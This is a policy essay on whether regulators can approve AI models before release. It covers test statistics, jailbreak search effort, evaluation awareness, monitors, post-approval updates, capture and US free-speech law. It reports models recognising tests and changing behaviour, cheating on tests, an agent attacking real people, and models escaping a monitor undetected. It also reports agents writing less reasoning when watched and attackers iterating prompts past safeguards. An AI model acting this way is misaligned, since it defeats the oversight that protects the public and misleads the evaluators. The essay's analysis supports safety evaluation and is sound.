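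### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

An authority can apply the rule of three to a general-purpose model, as a developer can to a neural network in an aircraft. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the authority can be 95% confident that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. After 3 million, the limit is one failure in a million. If the public sends the model 100 million similar requests a day, these limits correspond to up to 300,000 and up to 100 failures a day, respectively.

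The tests have to be independent and resemble real requests. Three million rewordings of 1,000 questions provide much less information than 3 million separate questions, because a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle most of the others safely too.

The rule does not hold for deliberate misuse. Suppose that one opening passage in 10 billion switches off the model's safeguards. A test with 3 million randomly chosen passages has a 0.03% chance of including one that does this. An attacker instead keeps changing the wording until a passage works, and can then post it online. The safeguards will fail close to 100% of the time for everyone who copies it.

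Searches for ways around a model's safeguards tend to succeed. By the end of 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, although doing so took its experts more than seven hours for one system.

An authority could instead measure the effort an attack takes, as people do with safes. The rule of three can be adapted to this if we assume that a team of testers has the same chance of success in each hour. After 200 hours without success, the authority can be 95% confident that such testers would find fewer than three bypasses per 200 hours on average. But at that limit, 1,000 equally skilled attackers spending ten hours each would find about 150. To bring that figure down to one, testers would have to search for 30,000 hours without success, which is about 15 years of work for one expert. AI agents could do much of this testing, though they may overlook tricks that a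 person would try.

The amount of work that will deter someone depends on the crime. Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual offender, but probably not a group prepared to spend a year in a laboratory.

### Models that recognise a test

Some dangers come from the model's own behaviour, with no attacker involved. An AI agent might break out of its test environment or hide a mistake from its user. A pre-release test is good evidence about such behaviour only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere.

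In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on findings AISI published on 2 December. The figure for the earlier Mythos Preview was about 29% of transcripts in Anthropic's own tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two tests differed, so comparing these figures doesn't show how large the change was. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

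Suppose a model under review for approval behaves well in all of 1,000 runs, but in 960 of them (96%) it considers whether it is in a test. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it does not consider this. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5%, based on those 40 runs, compared with 0.3% based on all 1,000. The 7.5% is a cautious limit, not an estimate, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it is not, or behave the same way in either case.

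It matters how much the awareness changes behaviour, but the evidence on that is poor. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they recognised the tests.

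An authority could require the developer to measure whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer would run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from records of real work, and compare how often the model misbehaves. If the true rates were 1% and 3%, about 770 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The method fails if the model recognises both versions as tests, so the realistic one needs convincing data and tools.

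Evaluators can also check a model by reading its reasoning. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI reviewer read GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading, and its answers made METR more confident.

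This check was stronger in 2025 than it is now. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make a model's actions checkable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

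Models also cheat on tests. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower limits because its monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test system.

These problems weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied why Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. In simulated repeats, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model dismissed the situation as simulated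 in its reasoning. An authority can therefore refuse a model with some confidence after a clear failure, but it has much less reason for confidence when it approves one after a clean result.

### Abilities that outgrow the tests

A test for dangerous abilities has to be hard enough that a dangerous model and a harmless one would get different scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes benchmarks that were too easy. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing code that exploits software flaws, but scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to the maximum, which hid much of the gap until researchers released harder benchmarks.

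METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The estimate becomes unreliable when few of the test tasks are long enough for the model to fail. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law set a limit of 24 hours, that interval would be consistent with a time horizon far below the limit or nearly three times it.

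Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but they take a lot of human work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That is a small expense for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. The bigger problem is that the work would occupy 20 specialists for four weeks, and new models may soon be too capable for those tasks to measure. METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

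A high score can also overstate what a model does in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, and real research is messier than a benchmark. The comparison gives an authority less reassurance about hacking, which resembles a benchmark more closely than research does because a break-in either works or fails and an attacker can often try again.

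### How far the frontier moves during a review

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the task length AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6 during a review of *t* months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. The table shows the task length the best models would reach by the end of a review if the trend continued.

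| Length of review | Growth of the frontier | A 27-hour frontier becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 10 months, the FDA's usual target | 6.9 times | 185 hours |

The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) changed several of METR's assumptions, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% each time. If the doubling time were off by 10% in either direction, task lengths would grow by a factor of between 5.8 and 8.5 over ten months. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is another reason not to write a fixed number of hours into law.

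A model does not become more dangerous during a ten-month review, so critics overstate the problem when they conclude that the approval would be obsolete on the day the authority granted it. If every developer waits ten months, the public gets each generation ten months late, but the models it uses improve as fast as before.

A long review does harm in other ways. During the review, the developer can use far better models internally than its customers can, and those customers include companies that defend computer networks. Any rival outside the law's reach gains ten months on the developer, and the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. The authority's evidence also becomes outdated, because a finding that a model adds little to what criminals can already do depends on which other models are available to them.

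A 30-day review avoids most of this but leaves no time to write new tests. The authority could prepare them while the developer is still training the model, as aviation regulators do during aircraft design. To do so, it would have to forecast the model's abilities, and the forecasts may be getting harder. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

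### What changes after approval

An approval covers the version the authority tested, but developers update their models often. If each of 12 monthly updates had a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year would be about 22%. Reviewing every update in full would be too slow. The authority could approve a plan for routine updates, as the FDA does for medical software, and require a new review when an update raises the model's score on a test of a dangerous ability.

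The authority can record a digital fingerprint of the approved model's parameters and use it to check that the same model is in service. *Certified Safe* lists covertly replacing an approved model as one way a company could evade the rules, and inspectors could detect this with a fingerprint if they had access to the company's computers. A fingerprint would not reveal changes to the filters around the model or to the tools it can use. A model that only answers questions may become much more dangerous if given a web browser, a payment account and permission to run code, so the approval has to specify the tools as well as the model.

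Fine-tuning is harder to control. Many developers let customers train a model further on their own examples, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Certified Safe* cites researchers who removed safeguards this way through a developer's online service, even though the developer could inspect the training examples. An authority could approve fine-tuning only for customers the developer has identified, or require the developer to repeat the safeguard tests on each modified version.

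The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main form of control. It recommends staged deployment, live data on how the model behaves, incident-handling procedures, and authorisation that the developer must renew. For example, a model might go to 1,000 customers, then to 100,000, with an approval decision before each step. Observing the model doing real work would also provide evidence that tests cannot.

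Staged release depends on monitors that catch bad behaviour. Developers commonly have one AI model check the actions and reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In its least protected simulated environment, AISI had models try to escape while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in under 15% of attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But an authority shouldn't approve a risky model merely because it will be monitored.

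### Harm before release, and models that nobody can recall

A review before release does not prevent harm that occurs earlier. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against real people or organisations while companies or governments were testing the agents. In one incident at AISI in July, agents in a cyber test with internet access took sustained action against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them. It was able to resume most of its work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

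The incident illustrates a risk of compulsory testing. A realistic hacking test gives the model a real attacker's tools, so the authority's own laboratory can cause harm. While the authority repaired its laboratory, every model would have to wait or, if the law set a deadline, go on sale untested.

Developers can also use a powerful model for months without selling it. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A strict review before release would make that choice more attractive, because the company could avoid the review and still use the model to write software and do research. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

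An authority could require approval at a stage other than sale. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training, but that is when an authority knows least about a model. The authority could instead require a review before a company lets a new model run code on its main systems or work without supervision. That stage is closer to the danger than either training or sale, but it is harder to see from outside, so the authority would need inspectors, computer logs and employees who are free to report violations.

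Open models raise the opposite problem, because nobody can recall them and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The authority should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without safeguards, and ask for stronger evidence than it would for a model that its developer can switch off. This rule would hold back some useful open models. Much of that loss would fall on researchers and small companies, since open models let them study and adapt a system without depending on its developer.

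### Who would make the decision

An approval authority needs people who understand the models, and most of them work for the developers. Even a skilled outsider depends on the company for evidence. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal whether they depended on redacted material.

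A public authority could demand the same evidence by law, but it would face the same conflict when explaining its decision. Competitors, courts and the public can't check an approval that rests on secrets. A second team with access to the full file could review the decision, but this would require even more experts.

Critics also expect capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk is high when a handful of companies supply the data, the specialists and the officials' likely next jobs. The 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous it can be for a regulator to rely on a manufacturer's account of its own product. Cooling-off periods, random assignment of outside testers and published reasons for each decision would reduce the risk of capture, but they would do less to reduce the agency's dependence on the companies' knowledge, which is the deeper problem.

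Large developers may even benefit from a strict regime. If a review costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of a year's revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. A high compute threshold, the usual reply to this concern, would exempt small companies, but as training becomes more efficient, the threshold either misses capable models or has to be lowered until it covers more companies. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a common test on which the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and a model with 7 billion had beaten it by late 2023. It also suggests subsidies for smaller applicants. These would cover the fee, but a start-up could still run out of money while it waited for a decision.

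A national authority has only partial control over foreign developers. It can forbid a foreign company from selling access to an unapproved model and forbid domestic data centres from running it, but it cannot prevent people from downloading parameters published abroad. Approval in one country therefore works best for the largest closed models, at least while they remain much more capable than open ones. If open foreign models caught up, a national approval regime would mainly restrict law-abiding domestic users.

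### The free-speech objection in the United States

American courts call a law that requires official permission before someone speaks a prior restraint, and they presume that it is unconstitutional. Opponents of approval argue that a model's code, parameters or answers are speech.

US courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's parameters or output. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government has more freedom to regulate those functions. The case for protecting a model's parameters is weaker than for source code, because people can't read ideas from billions of numbers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida,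 hearing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The objection is strongest against a review of what a model says, such as the political part of China's filing system, and weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network. A law that banned publishing a model's parameters would probably be harder to defend than one that regulated a paid online service.

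The approval procedure also affects whether a law is constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and ensure a prompt court ruling. If judges applied those conditions to AI models, a law modelled on drug approval would be vulnerable to challenge, because it makes the developer prove safety and keeps the product off the market until the authority decides, however long that takes. A short emergency order that officials must defend in court would be more likely to survive. The constitutional risk therefore gives legislators a reason to prefer a law that allows an untested model to be released if the authority misses a deadline.

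### What liability, audits and incident reports would do instead

None of the alternatives to approval requires an official to predict how a model will behave, and each covers something that a review at release misses.

| Method | When it acts | Does it cover internal use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at release | Before sale | No | A clean test result is weak evidence of safety |
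| Liability | After harm | Yes, if victims can trace the harm | The company may be unable to pay |
| Audits | At intervals | Yes | The models change between audits |
| Incident reporting | After an incident or near miss | Yes, if the law says so | It relies on someone noticing and reporting |

By Shavell's criteria, liability works well for frequent harms that victims can trace, such as a faulty agent deleting customers' files, but not for the disasters that approval is meant to prevent. A company worth $10 billion that causes $50 billion of harm can pay for at most a fifth of it. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers have no record of such disasters to base prices on.

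Auditors can examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, what it lets them do internally, and whether managers released a model against the advice of their own safety staff. But annual audits can miss important changes. At METR's doubling rate, the length of the tasks that models can do grows tenfold between one annual audit and the next. An auditor who arrives in January may never examine a model that the company starts using in February and replaces in August. Auditors with continuous access would avoid this gap, though they might become too close to the company.

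Incident reports show what happened in the real world, so they don't depend on whether a model recognises a test. They are most useful when they cover near misses. AISI's account of its July incident showed other laboratories which controls had failed, so they didn't have to learn this from a worse incident. An approval authority could use such reports to add tests for the dangers they describe. But reports cannot prevent the first disaster of a new kind, which is a serious limitation when a single failure could kill thousands of people.
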